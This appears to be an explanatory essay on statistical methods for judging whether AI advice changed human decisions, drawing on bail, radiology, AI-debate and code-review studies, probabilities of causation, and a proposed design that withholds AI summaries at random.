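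In the version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* published in 2025, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that showing the recommendation did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions. They present this result as an illustration of their method because the data cover only about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial.

The missing outcomes don't matter to someone who asks only whether the output changed decisions, because the court recorded a decision in every case.

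Imai and colleagues also sort cases by how the arrested person would respond to the judge's decision. In a "safe" case, the person would not commit a new crime whether released or detained. In a "preventable" case, the person would do so only if released, and in a "risky" case, the person would do so either way. They assume that nobody would commit a new crime only if detained. This differs from the table of two companies, which sorts cases by how the overseer's decision would respond to the assistant.

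A helpful recommendation should make the judge stricter in preventable cases and more lenient in safe ones. Nobody can see which type a person is, so Imai and colleagues estimate the probability of each type from age, criminal history and similar data. That works only if the data include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behavior. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may have heard about a job or family missing from the data, and they test how much such gaps could change the results. Their early analysis found little overall effect on decisions, but tentative signs that the recommendation made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward risky men.

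### Right advice against wrong advice

Some experiments give correct advice in some cases and deliberately wrong advice in others to test how far people's decisions depend on what the assistant recommends. An early and often cited example is a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the software's rating was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

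These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how the readers would have done without advice. Suppose a group scores 80% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice. If its members would score 70% alone, right advice raises their score by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 50. If they would score 25% alone, the effects are 55 points and 5 points. To measure the two effects separately, an experiment needs a third condition in which people see no advice.

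Without that condition, researchers can also overcount the errors an assistant causes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Some residents might have made the same mistake alone, as the physicians in the primary care study often did. Researchers could estimate how many errors the advice added by taking the rate of matching errors when the advice is shown and subtracting the rate when it is hidden.

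### A second look without the assistant

Staged disclosure gives every overseer a recorded first judgment, but the overseer might have changed it after a second look even without seeing the assistant's output. A reconsideration control measures how often that happens. After recording a first judgment, overseers are randomly assigned either to see the output or to a control group. The control group gets the same pause, the same access to the evidence and the same request to decide again. This design measures what the output adds to a second look.

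In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025), twenty doctors and medical students each scanned the same five patients, who had lumps in the thyroid gland. They rated how suspicious each lump looked, ran an AI system on the ultrasound machine and then rated the lump again. Edström and colleagues used these ratings to work out whether each participant was in effect recommending a biopsy. Average accuracy was 69.8% before the AI and 69.2% after it.

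| Biopsy recommendation after seeing the AI's diagnosis | Cases |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 79 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 4 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 7 |
| **Total usable cases** | **90** |

The accuracy figures suggest that almost nothing happened, yet participants changed their recommendation in 12% of cases. (A net loss of three correct recommendations in 90 would be 3.3 points. The published averages fell by less, perhaps because they give each participant equal weight, although some had fewer usable cases.)

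Edström and colleagues attribute all 11 changes to the AI's feedback, but their experiment can't establish this. Everyone rated the lump first without the AI and then with it, so there was no comparison group that rated it twice without the AI. Students made seven of the changes, less experienced doctors three and experienced doctors one. The AI may have influenced beginners more, or beginners may be more likely to change their minds anyway.

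The participants also influenced the AI's output, because each chose the image it analyzed. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% on the same five patients, depending on who was scanning. Two people using the same tool on the same case may therefore receive different advice, which also happens when overseers ask a chatbot the same question in different words.

Asking people why they changed their answers is a poor substitute for a control group. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms with AI and explained any rating they changed. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, some said they trusted it more than their first judgment, and the rest had another reason or an unclear one. The three groups were roughly similar in size. Even a resident who credits the AI with finding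 a lesion might have noticed it on a second look without it.

It is better to compare the final decisions of the two groups than to count how often people in each group change their minds. The comparison should be separate for cases where the summary recommended approval and cases where it recommended blocking. Suppose 12% of overseers change their decision after seeing a summary and 7% of the control group change theirs without one. The 5-percentage-point difference can understate how many decisions the summaries changed, because a summary can also prevent a change by reassuring an overseer who would otherwise have switched to "block" on a second look.

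### When an AI helps people judge AI output

People who supervise AI systems increasingly have to judge answers on subjects they don't know well. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and one proposed solution is to have another AI help the judge. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers. In a consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer the experimenters assigned to it, which may be wrong.

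Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested AI debate and AI consultancy on people, as part of a series of experiments with 507 participants. Each participant chose which of two statements about a little-known scientific or technical subject was true, saw a debate or consultancy about it, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both the debaters and the consultant.

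| Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after the debates was statistically significant, but the small decline after the consultancies was not. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct their beliefs, but they had no group that reconsidered its answers without a debate or consultancy. This gap is serious because the debate group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. If many of its members were unsure and guessed again, their accuracy would have risen toward 50% without any debate.

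Comparing the two formats avoids part of this problem, since both groups reconsidered after reading AI arguments. Accuracy was about nine points higher after the debates than after the consultancies. With roughly 100 people in each condition, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Another part of the work gives some indirect evidence about reconsideration. After reading a debate, some participants discussed it with other people and then answered a third time. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, so further thought and discussion did not help on average. But they had already read the debate, and people may change their minds more readily at the first opportunity than the second.

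The consultancy result is another average that could hide changes in both directions. The consultant argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. If it was equally persuasive on both sides, it could have changed many people's answers without changing average accuracy. To check this, we would need separate results for the two kinds of session.

Carro and colleagues did find such a pattern when an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, took the place of the human judge. They instructed the model to hold either a correct or an incorrect general belief about the subject. Consultancy lowered the model's overall accuracy only from 51.5% to 48%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the correct belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the incorrect one. In both cases, the arguments moved the model away from its starting belief. People may respond differently, but the example shows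 that a small average change can hide larger changes in opposite directions.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports how often human judges moved from a true answer to a false one and how often they moved the other way. The judges had either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and assessed factual claims after a debate or a consultancy. Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy and to fewer changes from true answers to false ones. Both formats involved AI arguments, so the comparison shows which kind of help works better, but not how people would have answered after reconsidering alone.

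### Learning that carries over to unaided cases

Overseers can apply what they learn from the assistant's output to cases where they don't see it, as could happen in the test with eight pairs of code changes. Suppose summaries raise an engineer's approval rate from 60% to 80%. After a month, the engineer has learned what the summaries check for and approves 75% of changes even when the summary is hidden. The trial then measures an effect of 5 points, although the summaries have raised the approval rate by up to 20 points.

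Dependence on the assistant could distort the result in the opposite direction. If the engineer gets worse at working alone, the assistant looks more helpful than it is, which may have happened in some earlier colonoscopy trials.

The analysis of the Wisconsin trial assumes that recommendations in earlier cases did not influence the judge's later decisions. To make this more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first arrest, and they cite evidence from the trial that fits the assumption. Using first arrests prevents the judge from remembering an earlier score for the same person, but the judge could still gradually learn how the algorithm weighs a criminal record and apply that to everyone.

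Carryover also affects experiments with AI debaters. Participants in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* judged an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies each, so an early session could have influenced how they approached a later one. Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate to avoid this, so they needed more participants and could not observe how people's trust develops with experience.

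### Unusual cases and unusual error rates

Difficult cases and AI errors are often far more common in experiments than in daily work, because researchers would otherwise wait a long time to see enough of them. The 20 brain scans contained 12 aneurysms, although only about 2% of people have one. Kim and colleagues first showed the radiologists five correct AI findings to build trust in the software, which may have made the later false alarms more convincing.

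An unusual mix of cases can alter people's judgment even without AI. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working without AI read a set of mammograms with an unusually high share of cancers. Compared with the original screening, they caught markedly more of the cancers and wrongly flagged markedly more healthy women. They may have become more suspicious because they kept finding cancer. People working unaided in an experiment may therefore judge cases differently than they would in a clinic.

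The error rate also affects the average effect directly:

average effect = (share of right advice × its effect) + (share of wrong advice × its effect)

Suppose correct advice raises accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. In an experiment where half of the advice is wrong, the average effect is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 points. If the same assistant is wrong in 5% of cases at work, the average effect there should be 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = +8 points. An assistant that appears harmful in the experiment could therefore be useful in practice.

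This correction requires researchers to report the effects of right and wrong advice separately. It also assumes that people respond to each piece of advice the same way at both error rates. Someone who sees an error in every second case will probably start checking. An overseer who has seen 50 correct summaries in a row may not check the next one, and a wrong summary could then lower accuracy by more than 30 points.

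### What a trial leaves open about each decision

Even a large, realistic trial with no carryover does not show which decisions the output changed. In Wisconsin, the judge saw a recommendation for cash bail in 335 cases and required it in 173 of them. When such recommendations were hidden, the judge required cash bail 43.3% of the time, which would be about 145 of the 335 cases. Showing the recommendation therefore led to roughly 28 additional cash bail decisions, but the trial data do not identify which of the 173 people were affected. More than 28 people could have faced bail because of the recommendation if, in other cases, the judge reacted against it and released someone who would otherwise have had to post bail.

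## How likely it is that the assistant changed one given decision

In a Wisconsin trial, 173 people faced cash bail after the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation for it. Showing the recommendation led to about 28 extra cash bail decisions. For any one of the 173, the trial therefore shows only that the probability that the algorithm made the difference is at least about 16% (28 out of 173).

The statistician Philip Dawid distinguishes the effects of causes from the causes of effects, much as WHO distinguishes "Can it?" from "Did it?". A randomized trial can answer questions about the effects of causes, which concern what will follow from a given cause. Questions about the causes of effects concern what produced something that has already happened.

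In *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019) give the example of a medicine that raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy. Two different accounts fit these results equally well.

| Out of every three children | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy only with the medicine | 2 | 1 |
| Healthy only without it | 1 | 0 |
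| Healthy either way | 0 | 1 |
| Ill either way | 0 | 1 |
| **Probability that the medicine made Ann healthy** | **100%** | **50%** |

In both accounts, two children in three are healthy with the medicine and one in three without it. A trial with a million children would measure those shares more precisely, but it could not show which account is correct, because no child both takes the medicine and goes without it.

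### The highest and lowest possible answers

The probability of causation is the probability that an outcome seen after an exposure would not have occurred without the exposure. For an overseer who saw a summary and approved, it is the probability that Y(0), the decision the overseer would have made without the summary, is "reject".

A trial usually can't give this probability exactly, but it can set limits on it. The invented company tossed a coin for each code change to decide whether overseers would see a summary. They approved 70% of changes with a summary and 60% without. Let c be the unknown share of all changes that the summary moves from "reject" to "approve". The trial gives the totals in this table, and c determines the other entries.

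| | Y(1): approve | Y(1): reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(0): reject | c | 40% − c | 40% |
| Y(0): approve | 70% − c | c − 10% | 60% |
| **Total** | **70%** | **30%** | **100%** |

No share can be negative, so c is between 10% and 40%. The overseer approved, so this case is among the 70%. The probability of causation is therefore between 14% (10/70) and 57% (40/70).

The same steps work for any trial. Let P1 be the rate of the outcome with the exposure and P0 the rate without it. Then c is at least P1 − P0, and it can't exceed P1 or 1 − P0. Dividing by P1 gives the bounds:

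lower bound = max(0, 1 − P0/P1)

upper bound = min(1, (1 − P0)/P1)

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, showed that these bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or assumptions. For example, the two companies with identical trial results both had approval rates of 60% with and without summaries, so the bounds for each are 0% and 67%. The true probability was 0% in company A, where summaries changed nothing, and 33% in company B.

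The formulas also treat P1 and P0 as known exactly. In Wisconsin, the true difference in cash bail rates could plausibly have been as small as one percentage point, which would put the lower bound at about 2% instead of 16%.

### When overseers choose whether to look

These bounds apply to a particular decision only if it resembles the decisions in the trial and if seeing the output was unrelated to how the overseer would have decided. Using a coin toss to choose whether the overseer sees the output guarantees the second condition. In ordinary work, an overseer may open the summary because they are unsure, and the trial alone no longer limits the probability that the assistant changed that decision.

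Records of ordinary use can help here. In *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, Dawid, Murtas and Musio (2018) imagine a court case about a different Ann, who took a drug and died. In a trial, 30 of the 100 people given the drug died, as did 12 of the 100 not given it. Among 200 people who chose for themselves whether to take it, 18 of the 100 who took it died, as did 24 of the 100 who didn't.

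Together, the two sets of figures are strong evidence against the drug, although the second set alone seems to favor it. The trial suggests that if none of the 200 had taken the drug, 12% of them, or 24 people, would have died. But 24 people died in the group that avoided the drug, so none of the 18 who took it and died would have died without it, and the probability of causation is 100%.

A company could combine a trial with its ordinary logs in the same way, provided that both cover the same kind of overseers and code changes. The result will rarely be so clear-cut, but a company that has run a trial should still keep its records of who chose to open a summary.

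### Wrong advice about knee scans

In the knee-scan study, each clinician read every scan both with and without the AI's diagnosis, which allows a check that most trials don't. The AI was wrong in 9.1% of the pairs of readings, or about 18 of the 200 scans. The next table breaks down that 9.1%.

| | Right with AI shown | Wrong with AI shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with AI hidden | 5.3 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
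| Wrong with AI hidden | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| **Total** | **6.1** | **3.0** | **9.1** |

Clinicians made errors in 3.0 of the 9.1 points with the AI shown (33%) and in 2.1 of the 9.1 with it hidden (23%). With only these two rates, as in an ordinary trial, we could say that a clinician who made an error after seeing wrong advice had at least a 30% chance (1 − 2.1/3.0) of being right without it. The upper bound would be 100%, because (9.1 − 2.1)/3.0 is more than 1.

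Counting the pairs gives a different answer. Clinicians made an error with the AI's help in 3.0% of pairs, and in 1.7% the same clinician was right with the AI hidden, which is 57% of the aided errors. Wang and colleagues did not calculate any of these probabilities. All of the probabilities are calculated here from the study's rounded percentages, so they could be off by a few percentage points.

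The gap between 30% and 57% comes from the 0.8 points where a clinician was wrong alone and right after seeing wrong advice. The lower bound uses only the net increase in errors, 1.7 − 0.8 = 0.9 points, and 0.9/3.0 is 30%. The direct count uses the full 1.7 points, and 1.7/3.0 is 57%.

Which figure is closer depends on whether ordinary inconsistency or distrust of the AI produced the 0.8 points. Inconsistency should make about as many correct readings wrong as wrong readings correct. If it produced the 0.8, it would therefore also account for roughly 0.8 of the 1.7 points, and the AI would have caused only the remaining 0.9. If distrust explains all of the 0.8, because clinicians looked harder and found the right answer, the AI changed every one of these readings, and 57% is correct.

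The direct count of changed decisions can also be low. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists read cases with and without AI, with a four-week washout in between. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 aided readings, and the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of them. Those 93 matches are weaker evidence of influence than they appear, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12, or 13%, had changed from right to wrong. The AI may still have influenced some of the 81, since a pathologist could have made one mistake alone and then adopted a different one from the AI.

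### If wrong advice never helped

Tian and Pearl discuss an extra assumption, monotonicity, that replaces the bounds with a single number. In epidemiology, it means that the exposure never prevents the illness. For the knee scans, it would mean that wrong advice never turns a wrong reading into a right one. The probability of causation then equals the lower bound, 30%. For the company with the coin toss, it would mean that a summary never turns an approval into a rejection, and the probability is then 14%.

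Assuming that wrong advice never prevents an error gives the lowest possible figure, because the net increase in errors is fixed at 0.9 points. If wrong advice prevented some errors, it must have added more than 0.9 points of new errors to produce the same net increase.

Monotonicity is doubtful for advice because people sometimes react against it. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) points out that some results would refute monotonicity, but none can confirm it. If errors had fallen when clinicians saw wrong advice, the assumption would have been false. Errors rose, which is consistent with monotonicity, but also with wrong advice causing errors in many readings and preventing them in a few.

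People often make this assumption without noticing. Tian and Pearl observe that epidemiologists use 1 − P0/P1 as the share of cases due to an exposure, although this is valid only if monotonicity holds and the comparison is fair. A company does the same when it divides its extra approvals by all approvals and calls the result the share its assistant caused.

Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, suggest a milder assumption, that the two potential outcomes tend to go together. In code review, this means that changes an overseer would approve with a summary are more likely than average to be approved without one. This is plausible, because some changes are obviously safe. Overseers would reject 40% of all changes without a summary, so they would have rejected at most 40% of the changes they approved with a summary if they had not seen it.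 This lowers the upper bound from 57% to 40%.

For the knee scans, the same assumption lowers the upper bound from 100% to 77%, the share of these readings that clinicians got right without the AI. The paired readings support the assumption. With the AI shown, clinicians made an error in 62% of the pairs where they had been wrong without it and in 24% of the pairs where they had been right.

### Evidence from the steps in between

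A reviewer can also examine the steps between the summary and the approval. For example, the overseer may have opened the summary, believed its claim that the change was safe and then dropped an objection. Confirming every step would not prove that the summary caused the approval.

Dawid, Humphreys and Musio calculated how likely it is that a cause produced an outcome when the steps between them have been observed. They assumed that each step affects the outcome only through the next one, and that researchers know from experiments how strongly each step affects the next. The probability that the first step caused the outcome is then the product of the probabilities that each observed step caused the one after it.

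In the example of Ann and the medicine, the trial alone gives bounds of 50% and 100%. If the chain consists of similar steps and Ann's record confirms all of them, the lower bound rises only to 58%, however many steps there are.

Some chains are more informative. If Ann could get the medicine only by prescription, and it cures everyone who would otherwise be ill, the probability that the prescription caused her recovery is exactly two thirds once we know she took it. It can't be higher because she might have recovered anyway. Evidence that she never took the medicine would show that the prescription did not cause her recovery.

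Some steps are more worth checking than others. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio imagine a row of 121 dominoes in which each domino has a 99.5% chance of falling if the one before it falls, and a 0.5% chance if it doesn't. If someone knocked over the first domino and the last is down too, the probability that the first caused the last to fall is at least 46.1%. Finding that the second domino also fell raises this lower bound only to 46.3%, because it was almost certain to fall. Finding that the middle one fell raises it to just over 50%.

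A log entry showing that the overseer opened the summary is often weak evidence that the assistant changed the decision. If overseers open nearly every summary, the entry adds almost nothing. A note in which the overseer withdraws a specific objection would be stronger evidence, because it records a later step between opening the summary and making the decision.

Knowing how a causal chain usually works can narrow the bounds on the probability of causation, even when the steps in one case are unknown. In the court example, the trial data alone put the probability that the drug caused Ann's death between 60% and 100%. Dawid, Murtas and Musio show that if the drug acts only through one intermediate condition, and the trial measured that condition, the upper bound can fall to 76%, while the lower bound stays at 60%.

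But advice probably works in several ways at once. A summary could change what an overseer believes about the code and also make them less inclined to read it. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Murtas, Dawid and Musio, 2016) covers cases where the measured step carries only part of the effect. In one example, measuring the step lowers the upper bound on the probability of causation from 100% to 81%. In another, the formula that includes the step gives an upper bound of 95%, which is worse than the 88% from the trial alone, so the extra measurement doesn't help. Nobody seems to have measured the strength of each step for AI advice in the way these calculations require.

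### Ratings, grades and incomplete information

Overseers often have more than two options. An engineer might block a change, approve it with conditions or approve it outright. Zhang and colleagues extended the probability of causation to ordered outcomes like these. With such outcomes, monotonicity alone doesn't give a single answer to every question, such as whether an outright approval would have been a conditional one or a block without the assistant. To get single answers, they also assume that the exposure moves nobody up by more than one level.

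Zhang and colleagues applied this to data on job training and income, with income divided into none, medium and high. For someone who had training and a high income, the probability that their income would have been lower without the training was 17% under the stronger assumption. With neither that assumption nor monotonicity, the probability could be anywhere from 17% to 88%. The one-level rule seems hard to defend for advice, because a summary that removes an engineer's only objection could move a decision straight from "block" to outright approval.

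For numerical ratings, Chaoge and colleagues let the investigator choose thresholds. Suppose an overseer rates a change on a scale from 0 (certainly block) to 100 (certainly approve), and gives it 85 after reading the summary. A reviewer could ask how likely it is that a rating of 80 or more would have been below 50 without the summary. Monotonicity doesn't give a single answer here either, because a summary that never lowers a rating could raise it by 2 points or by 60. The reviewer should choose the thresholds in advance, because looser thresholds make it easier to conclude that the summary changed the rating.

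A company might have one report that gives approval rates by engineers' experience and another that gives them by the size of the code change, but no data on the two combined. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, treat each such piece of information as a constraint and have a computer search for the highest and lowest probabilities of causation that satisfy all of them. In their simulations, this gave tighter bounds than earlier formulas. The method can also use partial knowledge of what affects what, but the bounds are only as reliable as that knowledge.

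### Adding the facts of the case

These bounds all describe a group of similar decisions, but a reviewer usually knows much more about the decision under investigation, such as who else the overseer spoke to. Bayesian drug assessment, which Lane, Kramer and Hutchinson helped to develop in the 1980s, can combine group data with the facts of the case by using the group data to set the prior probability and the facts to set the likelihood ratios.

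Suppose a clinician misread a knee scan after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. Under monotonicity, the prior probability that the AI caused the error is 30%, or odds of 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. The reviewer then finds a fact that is four times as common in errors the AI caused as in other errors. This raises the odds to 4 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 1.71, which is a probability of 63%.

Uncertainty in the prior carries over to the result. If the reviewer assumes only that the two potential readings tend to go together, the prior could be anywhere from 30% to 77%, and the same fact gives a result between 63% and 93%. An upper bound of 100% would be useless as a prior, because no evidence could lower it.

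In the software case, the overseer recorded "block" before opening the summary, so the prior should come from decisions that also started with "block". Suppose a trial finds that 20% of overseers who first choose "block" switch to "approve" after reading a favorable summary, and 10% of a control group switch after reconsidering without one. The lower bound on the probability that the summary caused a given switch is 1 − 10/20, or 50%, which gives prior odds of 1.

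Two weeks later, with the summary hidden, the overseer went back to "block". In the earlier invented figures for borderline cases, this had a likelihood ratio of 2. The colleague's message about the passed tests counts in the other direction. Suppose overseers receive such a message in 15% of the switches that a summary causes and 60% of the others, for a ratio of 0.25. The result is

1 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.5,

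or a probability of 33%. With the milder assumption, the prior could be as high as 90% and the result as high as 82%. The Naranjo-style scale rated this case "probable" with a score of 6. The Bayesian calculation gives a less tidy answer, but it shows how much depends on the colleague's message and on whether summaries ever discourage a switch.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each fact adds separate information. If the second review also left out the colleague's message, the ratio for the return to "block" should be closer to 1.

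### Where the likelihood ratios could come from

The 15% and 60% figures are invented, and nobody has published such ratios for AI advice. A trial with a control group that reconsiders without the assistant could supply some of these ratios, because the assistant can't have caused any of that group's switches.

Suppose that half of the overseers who switch after a summary are new to that part of the code, compared with 20% of those who switch in the control group. In the trial above, and assuming monotonicity, half of the switches after a summary would have happened anyway. Overseers new to the code should make up 20% of that half, as they do in the control group. Let a be their share of the switches that the summary caused:

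0.5 × a + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

So a is 80%, and the likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4. If an overseer switched and was new to the code, the odds that the summary caused the switch are 1 × 4 = 4, or a probability of 80%.

This works best for facts that were fixed before the summary appeared, such as the overseer's experience. The summary can affect later facts, such as whether the overseer reopened the code, even when it doesn't change the decision. Part of the ratio for the return to "block" could come from measuring how often overseers contradict themselves without the assistant. Experts could only guess at the remaining ratios.

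Choosing the group matters as much as choosing the ratios. Suppose the whole 10-point effect in the coin-toss company comes from borderline changes, which make up a quarter of the total. Overseers approve 60% of these with a summary and 20% without. The lower bound for a borderline change is then 67%, compared with 14% for all changes together. A reviewer who used "borderline" to choose the group must not count it again as a fact about the case. The company should also define the groups before anyone looks at the case, so that no one can try several and report the one that gives the desired answer.

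### Predicting the unaided decision

A model of how a particular overseer decides could provide a more personal starting point. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, built one for people who predicted whether patients had diabetes. It first uses decisions made without AI to learn how much weight people give to each piece of information about a patient. It then estimates how AI assistance changes those weights. When people see the AI's recommendation immediately, the model has to infer what they would have decided on their own.

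The model predicted people's final decisions better than the alternatives that Li and colleagues tested. It does not assume monotonicity, because it allows for people who distrust the AI and move away from its advice. But a model can predict final decisions well and still be wrong about what the person would have decided unaided in each case. If it has no earlier decisions from a person, it assumes that they decide like an average participant. It also treats each task separately, so it would miss habits that an overseer picks up over months of using an assistant.

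Wang and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate when the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them, based on the AI's output, the clinician's specialty and the difficulty of the scan. They then simulated hiding the AI's diagnosis for the 16 riskiest scans. Misleading events fell by 41.7% and correcting events by only 3.2%. However, they assumed that clinicians who didn't see the AI's diagnosis would give the same answer as in the unaided round, which is doubtful because clinicians may judge the same scan differently a second time.

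Even an accurate prediction of the unaided decision doesn't give the probability of causation. Suppose a model estimates that an overseer has a 30% chance of approving a certain change without the summary and an 80% chance with it. If the overseer sees the summary and approves, the probability that they would otherwise have rejected the change is between about 63% (1 − 30/80) and 88% (70/80). This differs from the predicted 70% chance of rejection without the summary because it takes into account that the overseer did approve, which may reflect something the model leaves out, such as the overseer's trust in the colleague who wrote the code.

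The range narrows as people become more predictable. If the chances were 5% without the summary and 95% with it, the lower bound would be about 95%. The range stays wide for borderline decisions, which are harder to predict.

### "More likely than not"

Civil courts often ask whether it is more likely than not that the defendant's action caused the harm. Murtas and colleagues express this as a probability of causation above 50%. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required that the exposure more than double the risk. If P1 is more than twice P0 and the comparison is fair, the lower bound is above 50%. In the court example, the drug multiplied the risk of death by 2.5, so the probability that it killed Ann was at least 60%.

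A smaller increase in risk doesn't show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause. Wrong AI advice multiplied the rate of errors on knee scans by only about 1.4, but the probability of causation could still be above 50%, and the direct count gave 57%.

The doubling rule fits common decisions particularly poorly. If overseers approve 60% of changes without a summary, no summary can double that rate. Even if they approved every change with one, the lower and upper bounds on the probability that the summary caused a given approval would both be 40%. For any given approval, the summary was then probably not the cause, although it persuaded overseers to approve every change they would otherwise have rejected.

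A threshold of 50% can also give a badly wrong total when a company applies it to many decisions. Suppose that, for each of 100 harmful approvals, the probability that a summary caused it is 40%. None of them passes the threshold, so the company would conclude that its assistant caused no harmful approvals, when the expected number is 40. If the probability were 60%, all 100 would pass, although about 40 would have happened anyway. Adding up the probabilities gives a better estimate of the assistant's overall harm than counting the cases that pass.

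## Combining case review with random withholding in daily work

To estimate how likely it is that a summary changed one approval, a company needs the facts of the case and the approval rates with and without summaries. Both should come from the same overseers doing their ordinary work. The company could get them by building a small experiment into its review software that withholds summaries at random, and by sending some of the cases to assessors. Nobody seems to have published results from combining the two methods, so the workflow described here is a proposed design, and its numbers are invented.

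### Four ways to handle a code change

For each routine code change, the assistant writes a summary. The software then draws a random number to determine whether the overseer must record a first judgment and whether the summary appears.

| Share of changes | First judgment | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | not requested | shown immediately |
| 10% | not requested | hidden |
| 10% | recorded | shown afterwards |
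| 10% | recorded, then a second request to decide | hidden |

For changes without a first judgment, the summary's average effect in ordinary use is the difference in approvals between when it is shown and when it is hidden. For changes with a first judgment, the company can see when individual overseers switch, and how many do so on a second look without any summary. The assistant writes a summary even when the software hides it, because the company needs to know what the assistant recommended.

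The log should contain the summary's full text, the assistant's version, the overseer's prompts, both judgments, and the time when anything else, such as a colleague's message, reached the overseer. It can't record whether an overseer pasted the code into another chatbot. If many do so when the summary is hidden, the summary's measured effect will be too small.

Two assessors then review every switch and a random sample of decisions that stayed the same. They don't know how the code change turned out or, at first, whether the overseer saw the summary.

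### Asking for a judgment by risk and at random

The requests for a first judgment are modeled on the staged disclosure proposed by Angioni and Di Bello, who call each request a software-embedded cognitive probe. They would use probes in risky encounters and in a random fraction of routine ones. Targeting risky encounters makes the probes more likely to catch known hazards, while random sampling gives a less biased estimate of how common a problem is.

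For example, a company might request first judgments only for changes to payment code, and find that overseers switch toward the assistant in 15% of them. That figure is weak evidence about the rest of the code, where a random sample might find 4%. Random probes can also reveal dependence that no risk rule covers, such as an engineer who can no longer name any concern about routine changes without reading the summary first. The company should analyze probes triggered by risk separately, because it didn't select them at random.

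Clinicians could bypass a probe immediately by giving a reason, and the software would log it. Angioni and Di Bello treat repeated bypassing as a warning sign but not as proof of harm. In the company's experiment, a bypassed case should still count in the group the software assigned it to. Overseers will probably bypass probes most often when they are busy, so dropping those cases would leave the groups with probes with a disproportionate share of decisions made at less busy times.

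Angioni and Di Bello also want hospitals to review high-risk cases in which the clinician accepted the AI's advice. Accepting it may be sensible, or it may mean that the clinician has stopped checking. Angioni and Di Bello are particularly concerned about output that is fluent, assertive or in line with what the clinician already thought.

Auditing only rejected advice could miss most of the problems. In *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026), Raj Ratwani of the US health system MedStar describes simulations in which physicians used AI drafts to answer patients' messages. When the draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, also warns that people may become less vigilant when an AI system rarely makes mistakes.

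Some hospitals collect reports of problems with AI. Duke Health is adding a flag to its safety reporting system so that staff can mark an event as involving an algorithm. Clinicians who know about AI help review some of these events. MedStar has a similar option, which Ratwani calls "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else for a problem the AI caused. A random sample includes cases whether or not anyone noticed a problem.

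### Testing the assessors against the random draw

The experiment can also test whether the assessors' verdicts are valid. Suppose the company collects 1,000 changes in each group where overseers record a first judgment, and in every case the overseer first wanted to block the change and the assistant recommended approving it. Overseers switch to "approve" in 200 cases with the summary shown and 100 with it hidden. Every file contains the summary and the time it appeared or would have appeared, so the assessors can rate all 300 switches without knowing which overseers saw the summary.

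| Assessors' rating | Switches with summary shown | Switches with summary hidden | Extra switches | Extra as share of those with summary shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probable" or "definite" | 120 | 40 | 80 | 67% |
| "Possible" or "doubtful" | 80 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| **All** | **200** | **100** | **100** | **50%** |

If the ratings were worthless, assessors would rate switches "probable" or "definite" about equally often with and without the summary. They gave these ratings to 60% of the switches with the summary shown and 40% of those with it hidden, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Among switches made with the summary shown, the estimates suggest that the summary caused at least two thirds of those with the higher ratings and at least a quarter of the others. These shares are uncertain even with 2,000 decisions, because the 80 extra switches in the top row could plausibly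 be from 56 to 104.

The test works only if the assessors can't tell who saw the summary. They can tell if a file includes a note that quotes it. In the extreme case, they would rate all 200 switches with the summary shown as "probable" and all 100 others as "doubtful". The top row would then contain 200 and 0, and the calculated number of switches caused by the summary would be 200, although half of those might have happened anyway.

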